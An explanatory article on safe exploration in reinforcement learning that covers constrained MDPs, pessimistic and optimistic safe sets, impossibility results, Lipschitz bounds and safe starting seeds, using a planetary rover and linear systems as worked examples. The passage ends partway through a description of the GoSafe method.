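# Prior knowledge for safe reinforcement learning: initial safe sets, Lipschitz bounds and Gaussian-process models

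## What safe learning asks of an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a control program, improves its behaviour by acting and observing what happens. In safe exploration, the agent must also meet a safety constraint throughout learning, not only afterwards. A new agent does not know which actions are dangerous, and it would usually find out by trying them. Until it has data of its own, it must rely on what its designers already know or assume about the world to stay safe.

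Safety during learning matters a good deal on real machines but hardly at all in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) name safety and the number of trials needed as the two barriers that largely confine reinforcement learning to settings that people can simulate accurately or for which they have good demonstrations.

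### A rover on unknown ground

Researchers often test their methods on a planetary rover. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) models its rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30°. Because of the radio delay, the rover can travel 20 metres before it gets new instructions, so nobody on Earth can stop it at the edge of a crater.

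The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. A state s records the rover's situation, here the grid cell it occupies. An action a is a move to a neighbouring cell. The dynamics f give the next state, s′ = f(s, a), or, if moves are random, the probability of each possible next state. A reward r(s, a) scores each step, for instance by the scientific value of the rocks there. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the rover got there. The agent learns a policy π, a rule that picks an action in every state. It usually looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count less.

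A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety requirement that the policy must meet even when ignoring it would earn more reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write that requirement. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses one of the plainest for a rover, requiring an unknown safety function g to stay at or above a known threshold h in every state the rover visits, g(s) ≥ h. The paper sets g(s) = −tan α, where α is the slope, so steeper ground scores lower, and h corresponds to a slope of 29°. About one in six cells on its 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain fails the test.

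For this rover, the effects of its moves are known but the locations of the hazards are not. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which a drone and a racing car have known obstacles but an unknown response to the controls.

### Why trial and error breaks constraints

An agent that only repeats the best action it knows will miss better ones, so it has to explore. The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes two common methods. Epsilon-greedy agents occasionally pick a random action, while R-max agents treat anything they have not tried as highly rewarding. Neither method tries to avoid dangerous states, and R-max would steer a rover towards a crater it had not explored.

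Adding a penalty for accidents to the reward does not help much, because the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it, and a neural network has to incur it many times. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) estimates that a standard deep-learning agent makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, during training. One remedy is to have a human watch the agent and block bad actions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person spent four hours overseeing an agent that played Atari games, while a second program learned to imitate the person's interventions. This prevented all of the simple catastrophes but only some of the others, and the human labour would not scale to harder environments.

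Much of the theory had avoided the difficulty by assuming ergodicity, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other state. This assumption fails for a helicopter that cannot fly again after a crash. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) observe that an ergodic world contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake, and they prove how badly thorough exploration can end in non-ergodic worlds.

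Work on safe exploration predates the 2010s, but much of its present form comes from that decade. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, dropped the ergodicity assumption and required the agent to remain able to return to its starting point with a probability that the user chooses. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, a method for tuning an unknown system that starts from a few settings known to be safe and gradually expands that set. SafeOpt can switch directly between any two safe settings, but a rover has to travel through the places in between, and Turchetta and colleagues adapted the method to that case in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year, described safe exploration as arguably the most studied problem on its list.

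### Three meanings of "safe"

Two methods that both promise safe learning may promise quite different things.

The strictest common requirement is that every state the agent visits meets a safety threshold, so that g(s) ≥ h at each step. This suits a rover that a single bad slope can wreck. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) rates such step-by-step constraints as significantly harder to satisfy than limits on a long-run total, because the policy has to stay inside the safe region regardless of random outcomes.

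A weaker and very popular promise limits the expected total cost of an episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Each step has a cost c(s, a), and the expected sum must stay within a budget d. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity to the constraint having the same mathematical form as the reward objective, which lets existing algorithms carry over. But if a rover incurs a cost of 1 for every step on ground that is too steep, and the budget is 1, a policy that takes one step on forbidden ground in every episode complies. So does a policy that avoids forbidden ground in 49 episodes out of 50 and spends 50 steps on it in the other.

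The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode (without discounting) keeps the probability of any violation at or below 5%. A low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps, since the second rover has only a 2% probability of a violation but an expected 1 unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable choice of cost can make the budget imply the probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent. A budget seems well suited to harms that add up, such as wear on the wheels, and poorly suited to harms that end the mission.

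The third meaning is that the system never leaves a region from which it can recover. A crater floor may be flat enough for every cell on it to meet the slope limit, while the walls are too steep to climb. Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on terrain with such a crater and found that neither the slope limit nor the ability to return was enough on its own. A version that respected the slope limit without checking for a way back soon got stuck. Another version, which ignored the slope limit and used a model in which every state was reachable, crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

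Recoverability depends on what the agent does next as well as its current state. In a small example by Moldovan and Abbeel, two policies begin with the same action from the same state. One gives the agent an 80% chance of getting home, while the other always leads to a trap, so the first action cannot be labeled safe or unsafe by itself.

### When the promise holds, and how firmly

Prajapat and colleagues note that most methods for constrained Markov decision processes ensure safety only for the final policy. That may be enough for an agent that trains in a simulator. Safety during learning is a stronger requirement. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) require the policy πₙ used in each episode n to keep its expected cost within the budget d. The agent may perform poorly in early episodes, but it must still satisfy this constraint. Because the constraint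 limits only expected cost, an agent can satisfy it and still enter an unsafe state. The paper leaves high-probability constraints on particular states to future work.

Guarantees also differ in strength. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels: constraints that hold with certainty, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the method only encourages. They also place expected-cost budgets in the third level. Certainty is possible when measurements are exact or their errors have a hard limit. With ordinary random noise, a run of unusual readings can always mislead the agent, so the guarantee holds "with probability at least 1−δ", where the designer picks δ. Murali and colleagues used δ = 0.05.

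Their guarantee covers all time steps together. A 99% guarantee for each separate step is far weaker. If failures are independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Turchetta and colleagues proved a guarantee for the whole run, but in their experiment they used looser error bounds aimed at safety per step, because the joint version makes the rover very cautious. δ accounts only for bad luck with the data, not for the chance that the designers were wrong about the world.

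### The set of plausible models

Whatever form the designers' knowledge takes, it can be expressed as a set of plausible models, which contains every description of the world that they have not ruled out. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every model in the set. Each new observation removes the models that are inconsistent with it, so the set shrinks and the agent can take more actions.

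Suppose the rover stands on cell A at the end of a strip of five cells. It can climb at most 30°, and its engineers have narrowed the terrain down to three maps, which give these slopes in degrees:

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Safe on every map | Safe on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes | yes |
| B | 12 | 18 | 24 | yes | yes |
| C | 16 | 26 | 38 | no | yes |
| D | 22 | 33 | 41 | no | yes |
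| E | 35 | 41 | 46 | no | no |

The pessimistic safe set contains the cells that are safe under every plausible model, here A and B, and the optimistic safe set contains those that are safe under at least one, here A to D. Whichever model is correct, the true safe set contains the whole pessimistic set and lies within the optimistic one. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) calls the two sets an under-approximation and an over-approximation of the true safe set. The agent moves only within the pessimistic set and uses the optimistic set to decide what to learn about. C and D are worth learning about because they may be safe, while E is unsafe under every plausible model.

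So the rover drives to B, where its sensor reads 16° with an error of at most 5°. The true slope is therefore between 11° and 21°, which eliminates Map 3. Cell C is safe on both remaining maps, so the rover may enter it. The sensor reads 27° there, which eliminates Map 1 and leaves only Map 2. Both safe sets now consist of A, B and C, and the rover has learned that D is too steep without entering it.

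Averaging the maps can make an unsafe policy look safe. The average slope at C is about 27°, so a rover that planned with the average would have gone there directly, although one of its three maps showed a slope of 38°. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example of a policy that is safe in the average of two equally likely worlds but unsafe under the actual uncertainty about which world is real. This can happen if, for example, a manoeuvre for getting out of a pit either always works or never does, with even odds. The rover's chance of escape is then 50%, however often it tries, but in the averaged model each attempt succeeds independently half the time, so ten attempts give a 99.9% chance.

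In practice, the set of possible dynamics is rarely a short list. In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) start from an initial uncertainty set U₀. After observing k trajectories, they keep the subset Uₖ of dynamics that would have produced exactly those trajectories, and they allow only starting points that are safe under everything in Uₖ. Wendl and colleagues use a band of all functions that stay within a stated distance of a predicted one, and this distance may vary by state. Their initial band F₀ is the agent's prior knowledge, which may come from old data or from a simulator with bounded error.

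A band contains infinitely many models, and checking a policy against the worst of them is generally intractable. Vignola and colleagues therefore draw a finite number of sample models, simulate a car in each, and reject any policy that breaks a slightly tightened cost constraint in even one. This is similar to the three maps, but it also requires enough samples for at least one to lie near the truth.

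### What the designer has to supply

Most of the prior knowledge engineers can offer comes in one of three forms. They may know a safe place or policy for the agent to start from. They may know a limit on how fast safety can change from one point to the next, called a Lipschitz constant, so that if one point is safe by a wide margin, the points close to it must be safe too. Or they may supply a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. A statistical model called a Gaussian process can use the kernel to predict the safety of places the agent has not visited and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Many methods need more than one of these forms of knowledge.

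Every resulting guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, then the agent stays safe". Brunke and colleagues state explicitly that safety guarantees can only come from such assumptions. The strip of five cells shows how a guarantee can fail when the assumptions are false. If all three maps are wrong, and the real slopes are 17° at B and 34° at C, the reading of 16° at B still fits Maps 1 and 2. The rover follows its rule correctly, certifies C, and drives onto a slope it cannot climb, and nothing it measured beforehand could have revealed the danger.

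Assumptions can also be too cautious to be useful. If Map 3 had shown 31° at B instead of 24°, the pessimistic set would have contained only A. All three maps agree at A, so measuring there would not have ruled out any of them, and the rover would never have left.

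## Checking whether safe learning is possible at all

The rover that could not leave cell A was safe there, and one of its three maps was correct, but it still could not learn anything. Its engineers could have found this out before launch by comparing the maps. It makes sense to run this kind of check first, because no algorithm can make up for prior knowledge that is too weak to support safe learning.

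### Two worlds that look the same

The impossibility results in this field mostly rest on one argument. Suppose two possible worlds both fit everything the agent has observed, but its next action is harmless in one and catastrophic in the other. Because its observations are the same, the agent must behave the same way in both worlds, so an agent that must be safe in both has to avoid the action. If only that action could reveal which world it is in, the agent must avoid it forever.

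*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) discusses an extreme case, the Heaven or Hell problem. One of two actions has an unboundedly good reward and the other an unboundedly bad one, and the agent can only guess which is which.

Letting the agent abstain helps surprisingly little. In the model that Liaw and Plaut study, the agent sees an input in each round and either abstains, which earns exactly 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that committing earns a positive reward at one familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 in every round or 1 − LT in every round, and the agent can't find out which by abstaining. If it never commits, it misses a total reward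 of T in the first case, but committing even once loses LT − 1 in the second.

Such a loss is usually called regret, the gap between the reward the agent collected and the reward the best choices would have collected. By the usual standard, a learner succeeds if its regret is sublinear, meaning that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. The agent cannot meet this standard in both worlds, because its regret grows at least in proportion to T in one of them. It had a safe action and a correct bound on how fast rewards change, but everything it met was too far from what it knew for the bound to help.

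Vignola and colleagues require prior knowledge to be broad enough to include the true dynamics and informative enough to certify at least one safe policy. The stuck rover's prior knowledge met both conditions, but the rover had no safe action for which its maps predicted different outcomes. A third condition is therefore that the agent can learn something by acting safely.

### A test that can be run in advance

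Ahmadi and colleagues turn these conditions into a definition. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020) gave an early version of it. An unknown map f⋆ takes the system from its current state x to its next state f⋆(x). The learner chooses the starting state, then observes the system without controlling it.

Besides the initial uncertainty set U₀ of candidate maps, the designer supplies a safety region S, which the state must not leave. A start is T-step safe under a map f if the state stays in S for T steps when it moves according to f. The T-step safe set is the pessimistic safe set of such starts, those that pass under every map still consistent with the data. Safe learning is possible if the learner can choose a finite sequence of starts that meets two requirements:

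- Each start lies in the T-step safe set computed from the data gathered before it.
- At the end, every surviving map agrees with f⋆, up to a chosen accuracy, at all starts that are truly safe.

A one-dimensional system shows how much depends on U₀. Let the next state be x′ = ax, where a is unknown, and let the safety region be the interval from −1 to 1. In the table below, only the designer's knowledge varies.

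| What the designer knows | Starts that are safe for one step | What the learner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = ax, with a between −2 and 2 | from −1/2 to 1/2 | a, from one start other than 0 |
| x′ = ax, with a any real number | only 0 | nothing |
| x′ = ax + b, with a and b between −2 and 2 | none | nothing |
| x′ = ax + b, with a between −2 and 2 and b between −1/2 and 1/2 | from −1/4 to 1/4 | a and b, from two different starts |

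In the first row, the state can at most double, so a start within 1/2 of zero cannot leave the region. If the learner starts at 0.5 and then observes 0.6, it can infer that a = 1.2 and that every start up to about 0.83 is safe. In the second row, any start other than 0 is unsafe for some large enough a. Starting at 0 is safe, but the next state is then 0 whatever a is, so the learner learns nothing about a. The third row adds an unknown push b, which could move the state from 0 to 2. No start is safe, so the learner cannot safely take even one measurement. The last row limits the push more tightly, which makes learning possible again.

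Whether safe learning is possible also depends on the horizon, T. With a between −2 and 2, the state could double at every step, so a start is safe for T steps only if it lies within 1/2ᵀ of zero. A learner that must leave the system running forever can start only at 0, and so learns nothing. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the learner gets information fastest when T = 1, since it can use each observation before it chooses again. If safe learning is impossible for one step, it is therefore impossible for every longer horizon. The first row shows that safe learning for one step can be possible even when it is impossible for a longer horizon.

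These examples assume exact measurements. When measurements have errors, a more cautious starting point can make the data worthless. If the sensor could be wrong by up to 0.1, a start at 0.5 would determine a to within 0.2 either way, but a start at 0.01 would determine it only to within 10 either way, which is no better than what the designer already knew.

### The general linear case

For a system with n state variables, the linear version is x′ = Ax, where A is an unknown n-by-n matrix. Ahmadi and colleagues describe S and U₀ each by a finite list of linear inequalities. A starting state x is safe if, for every matrix A in the uncertainty set, Ax satisfies all the inequalities that define S.

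The set usually contains infinitely many matrices, so they can't be checked one by one. For a fixed start, finding the worst matrix is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. Every linear program that maximises something has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives an upper limit on how bad the worst matrix can be. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore replace each worst-case problem with its dual, so they can search for a start and a proof of its safety together in a single linear program.

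Their algorithm solves this program repeatedly, as follows:

1. Find the cheapest start that is safe under every remaining matrix. (The designer may attach a cost to each start.)
2. If this start is a linear combination of earlier ones, shift it slightly towards a safe point in a new direction. Without the shift, the learner could have predicted the result from the earlier ones.
3. If the safe set offers no new direction and more than one matrix still fits the data, stop and report that safe learning is impossible.
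4. Otherwise run the system, record the result and discard the matrices that do not fit. After n starts in independent directions, only the true matrix is left.

The report in step 3 applies to every possible learner, not just this algorithm. Any other learner must choose its first start from the initial safe set, and the algorithm's data already determine the outcome of every start in that set. The learner's first observation therefore gives no information beyond the algorithm's data, so its second start must also lie in the algorithm's final safe set. The same reasoning applies to every later start.

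When safe learning is possible, n trajectories are enough. A learner with no safety constraint would generally need n too, so the constraint does not increase the number of trajectories needed. In each of 100 randomly generated problems with four-dimensional states, the algorithm found the true matrix after four trajectories.

A learner may have to use each result to choose its next start. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which the state is two numbers that must both stay between 1 and 3. The unknown matrix has diagonal entries between 1 and 2 and off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. At first only the start (1, 1) is safe. Suppose the system moves from there to (1, 2). The top row of the matrix must then be (1, 0), and the bottom row must be (t, 2 − t) for some t between 0 and 1. This makes (2, 1) a safe start, since it leads to (2, 2 + t), and the result reveals t. A learner that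 had to choose all its starts in advance could only have repeated (1, 1). An initial safe set with a single point can be enough if the outcome there distinguishes between the candidate matrices.

Longer trajectories carry more information but are harder to certify as safe. For two-step safety, Ahmadi and colleagues show that about n/2 trajectories are usually enough. If the system must stay safe forever, one is usually enough, but this result assumes that every matrix in U₀ would eventually shrink the state to zero. When measurement errors have a known limit, they can also compute the exact one-step safe set. The guarantee of either finding the exact matrix or proving the task impossible applies to noise-free data and always requires U₀ to contain the true matrix.

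### When the safe set stops growing

An agent seldom needs to identify its whole system. The rover could do its job well without knowing the slope of every cell, as long as it could reach the best rocks. A negative result on the test above therefore doesn't always rule out good performance, and regret better measures what the agent loses.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies a learner that picks an action a in each of T rounds. An action is safe if f⋆(a) ≤ 0, so low values are safe here, unlike with the rover's g(s) ≥ h. The learner knows a family of functions that contains f⋆, starts with some safe actions, and receives a noisy measurement of f⋆ at each action it takes. With high probability, it must be safe in every round. Its regret is its extra loss compared with the best safe action.

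Suppose the learner has reached a set P of safe actions, each worse than the best safe action by at least c, and even exact knowledge of f⋆ on P would not prove any action outside P safe. Then for each action outside P, some function in the family matches f⋆ on P but makes that action unsafe. A safe learner can therefore never leave P, and its regret over T rounds is at least cT. If c is 0.1, its regret is at least 100 over 1,000 rounds. Better measurements would not help, because the argument already assumes exact knowledge of f⋆ on P.

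Their simplest example has a linear constraint, f·a ≤ 0, with an unknown vector f and a single known safe action, a = 0. Since f·0 = 0 for every f, measuring the constraint there gives no information about f, just like the start x = 0 in the second row of the table. They also consider the constraint f·a ≤ b, where b is positive and the learner knows that all actions within distance b of zero are safe. For linear losses, they give an algorithm that stays safe and whose regret grows roughly as (d/b)√T, where d is the number of components in an action. Halving b doubles this bound, and when b = 0, as in the first example, the regret is linear in T.

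Whether safe learning is possible generally depends on how much the learner gives up when it replaces the action it would like to take with one it can certify as safe, and on how much it learns from the certified action. Sridharan and Yoo define a measure of this trade-off and prove that if its average stays above zero for every way of choosing the certified action, no safe learner can have sublinear regret. The proof assumes an unfavourable case in which unsafe actions look just as attractive as the best safe one. The result concerns the limit of many rounds, so it gives no estimate of how soon a learner will get stuck.

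### Constraints that hold only on average

The obstacle disappears if the learner only has to keep its total violation sublinear. It can then choose from the optimistic safe set, which contains every action that might be safe. Some of these actions will be unsafe, but the learner learns something about f⋆ from each mistake. Sridharan and Yoo bound the total violation using the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new observation can still surprise a learner that knows the family of functions. This number is small for linear constraints, so the learner makes few serious violations. It also doesn't need a useful initial safe set.

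The drawback is that the same learner would drive into a crater to find out how steep it was. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) criticise totals that let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones, since avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. They count only the violations, and still achieve sublinear regret and violation, assuming only that some policy meets the constraints.

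This assumption is too weak when the constraint applies to every round. In *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) prove that an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps costs below a threshold in every round has linear regret in general. Stradi and colleagues report that this is true even in simple bandit problems, where the learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options with unknown average rewards and costs. Trying one option reveals nothing about the others, so any untried option may break the limit.

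Both groups get around the result by assuming that the learner knows a strategy that meets the threshold by a margin. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and the known option costs 0.3 on average. The learner can then try an unknown option with probability up to 2/7 and otherwise use the known one. Even if the unknown option always costs 1, the expected cost is 5/7 × 0.3 + 2/7 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit.

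Whether this trick is safe depends on what the constraint measures. Liaw and Plaut observe that methods of this kind generally need a known amount of slack and a limit on how bad a single violation can be. A two-in-seven chance of driving into a crater would not be safe in any ordinary sense. The trick therefore applies to budgets on expected cost, while a constraint that must hold in every visited state still requires something that links the untried option to the tried ones.

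If a strategy satisfies the constraints with room to spare but the learner does not know it, the method of Stradi and colleagues can still keep the total violation below a constant, however long learning goes on. The proofs in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show that this constant comes from an initial phase in which the learner estimates a safe policy. Each episode of that phase may violate the constraints by up to a fixed amount, but with high probability there are no violations afterwards. Starting without a known safe strategy is therefore reasonable if the system can survive these limited early violations.

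### One measurement of a moving system

Most of these results treat time as separate rounds. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, ask how little information is enough to keep a system safe when it moves continuously. The state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, f is the system's drift and g determines how the controls act on it. A known function φ is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary.

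They prove that if f is unknown, no controller can guarantee safety from a single observation of the state, even if it knows g exactly. If the state is at a boundary point where ∇φ is not zero, then for any input u the controller picks, the drift could equal −∇φ − g(x)u. This drift cancels the effect of the input, so φ falls at the rate ‖∇φ‖² and the state leaves the safe region at once. The proof uses the two-worlds argument again, with the bad world chosen to defeat whichever input the controller picks.

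Safe learning becomes possible once the controller has a history of any positive length, because it then has a record of how the state was just moving under a known input. Since the drift varies continuously, it will be nearly the same in the next instant, so the controller can correct its input and push the state back inwards. The method of Ray and colleagues does not require exact knowledge of g. It requires only the directions in which the controls act, such as that turning a bicycle's handlebars left turns the bicycle left, and their strength to within known factors. In one simulation, the safe region ran from −0.2 to 0.2, and the method kept the system inside it from a start at 0.1999, where the default controller would have driven it out.

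This result differs from the third row of the table, where an unknown push ruled out every start, because the system in the table can jump from 0 to 2. A continuous system has to pass through all the points in between, and a fast enough controller can react on the way. The result therefore relies on idealised conditions, with exact observations and controls strong enough to make any correction, and the guarantee for reinforcement learning holds only as the time between samples shrinks to zero. Ray and colleagues leave noise and discrete time to future work. Any real controller reads its sensors at intervals, so its designers would also need to know how far the system can move between readings.

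### Agents that rule nothing out

Cohen and colleagues prove that a designer can't safely avoid all this by building a very general agent that makes no assumptions about its world and eventually learns to act well in any world.

They study asymptotically optimal agents. An agent's value is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted, on a scale where 1 means receiving the maximum reward forever. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its value converges with probability 1 to the best value achievable from its current position. This is a modest standard, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible within the trap.

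Leike (2016) had already warned, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that exploration might lead an agent into a trap from which it could not recover. Leike linked asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret only for environments in which agents can recover from their mistakes. Low regret is a stricter standard than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with what was possible at the beginning. Agents built to achieve low regret in environments that allow recovery unsurprisingly fall into traps in others. Cohen and colleagues show that even asymptotic optimality, the weaker standard, is dangerous to pursue.

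According to their theorem, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps meeting a recognisable situation in which following a certain course of action for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer harm itself. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never harm itself.

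The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. An agent already receiving nearly the maximum reward forever would have no reason to explore.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a rover has driven into a crater nine times without benefit and, though it keeps returning to the rim, will never drive in again. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one except that a tenth descent brings the maximum reward forever. A computer program could describe this world, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. Because the rover never makes the tenth descent, its experience is the same in both worlds. But in the second world it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something clearly lower, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. The same reasoning applies after any number of descents, so the rover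 must go on making them forever.

If each descent has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the rover, the rover's chance of surviving 1,000 descents is at most about 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is less than one in 20,000. A milder version of the theorem covers agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

The argument about two worlds also applies to actions that might be very good. An agent has to try such an action if it must do well in every possible world, but it has to avoid any action that might be catastrophic if it must also be safe in all of them. When the set of possible worlds is broad enough, the same action might be either, so the agent can't meet both requirements.

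### How far the theorem reaches

Cohen and colleagues' result concerns agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. They chose this broad class because the real world is not a small Markov decision process that an agent can observe completely, and they expect the problem to persist as AI advances. That is a good reason to take it seriously, but the result does not apply to an agent whose designers have given it a narrower class of environments. The proof depends on the imaginary world with a reward for the tenth descent. If the designers can rule that world out, the agent does not need to keep going back.

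An agent that rules out no computable environment can still avoid this fate if it gives up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent, assigns some probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The agent thinks it equally likely that the second will begin to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time and that it will never give any. At the start, a single try of the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another try is no longer worth the reward it would lose. Such an agent may miss something good,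 and whether it stops exploring before it comes to harm depends on the probabilities it started with. Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

Slightly narrowing the class of possible environments may not be enough. If the designers assume only that the world follows fixed rules, so that the tenth descent into a crater is just like the first nine, the rover doesn't need to repeat each descent endlessly. But a crater it has never entered might still offer the maximum reward forever, and a single visit could destroy the rover. To be both safe and successful, the agent needs a reason to think that unvisited places resemble visited ones, which a Lipschitz bound or a kernel can provide, and a safe place to start from.

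## Supplying a safe starting point, and what to do without one

Engineers usually know at least one thing their machine can do without harm. This may be a single controller setting or a complete policy that is safe in every world they consider possible. A stronger claim about what is safe lets the agent do more from the start, but the engineers need better grounds for it.

### Four kinds of safe seed

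The weakest claim is that one particular input is safe. It suits an agent that learns from separate experiments, as SafeOpt does. The agent picks a list a of controller settings, runs the robot from a fixed starting state and measures how safe the run was. With the threshold set to 0, the designer must be certain that g(a) ≥ 0 for one choice of a, but that choice may perform terribly. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*. A controller that barely moves the arm is good enough to start with. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) suggest finding such a setting with a simulator, a physics-based model or controlled experiments on the hardware. A simulator too crude to find the best setting may still identify one that keeps well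 clear of the obstacle.

The claim covers only the fixed starting state. If the robot may start in different states, the setting has to be safe from all of them. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, since a pole that a motor is balancing falls over when the motor stops.

A rover does not return to its starting point between experiments, so it needs a set of state-action pairs, which are cells paired with moves that are safe there. The designer must be certain that every pair is safe and that the moves connect the cells, or the rover could get stranded. Demonstrations are a natural source of pairs, because the rover can repeat any move that a human driver made from the same cell. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, designed by Kosoy, that takes an action only if it has seen a mentor take it in the same state. In a world with finitely many states, the agent's regret stays finite as long as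 the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. But Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, and that an action that used to be safe may become unsafe if the environment changes.

Stability near one state is a stronger claim about a controller, because it covers a whole region of states, including ones nobody has tried. From anywhere in this region of attraction, the controller brings the system back to its target and keeps it inside the region on the way. Engineers can often design such a controller by hand, since many systems behave almost linearly close to a resting point such as a pole's upright position. It is harder to know how far the region extends, and knowing that the controller works for small disturbances is not enough if the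 agent will rely on it after large ones.

The strongest claim is that a policy is safe under every plausible model. This holds only if one of those models describes the real environment. The claim usually comes from testing a cautious controller in a simulator with a known error bound. Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. both start from this kind of knowledge.

### Why a seed needs slack

An agent cannot expand its safe set from a seed that is only just safe. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the agent has established that g(a) is at least l, then every setting within l/L of a must also be safe. The version of SafeOpt that Sukhija and colleagues describe uses this rule to expand its safe set. Before the first experiment, l is 0 at the seed, because the designer has guaranteed only that the seed is safe. The rule therefore certifies no other setting until the agent has tested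 the seed and found that it has some safety margin.

Suppose L is 2 and the seed's true safety value is 0.6. Once the agent has established that the value is at least 0.4, it can certify every setting within 0.2 of the seed. Perfect measurements would extend this distance to 0.3. But if the true value is exactly 0, repeating the experiment can never raise a correct lower bound above 0, so the agent cannot certify any neighbour. It also cannot certify any if the seed has some margin but the agent cannot measure it accurately enough to distinguish it from zero.

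The controller that barely moves the arm is therefore a good seed as well as an easy one to find. It keeps the arm far from the obstacle, so it probably has a large margin. A controller that performs well by running close to the limit may be a worse seed.

### Two safe regions with a gap between them

The seed also determines which safe actions the agent can ever reach. Let a be a single controller gain between 0 and 10, and let g(a) equal 1.5 minus the distance from a to 2.5 or 7.5, whichever is nearer. The gain is safe from 1 to 4 and from 6 to 9, with an unsafe gap in between, and L is 1.

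An agent with exact measurements and a seed at 2 measures g(2) = 1, which certifies every gain from 1 to 3. It then tries 2.5, where g is 1.5, and certifies every gain from 1 to 4. It can never reach the right-hand region, because any gain a in the left-hand region has a margin of at most 4 − a but is 6 − a away from the right-hand region, so the margin always falls short by at least 2. If the best performance is at a gain of 8, the agent will never find it, although an agent with a seed at 7 would have found it easily.

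Sukhija and colleagues prove in general that if SafeOpt cannot reach the best safe setting from its initial seed, no data it collects later will make that setting reachable. They found such a gap between safe regions when they tuned the controller of a simulated robot arm, so the problem is not limited to invented functions. A designer who knows a safe setting in each region can supply both, but a designer who knows only one cannot tell whether the other region exists.

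### Crossing the gap with backup policies

SafeOpt commits to a setting and then waits for the result. But a robot usually takes some time to fail, and something can watch it and step in. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to try settings that the agent cannot certify in advance. Their method has three stages:

1. The agent runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it has explored the safe region around its seed.
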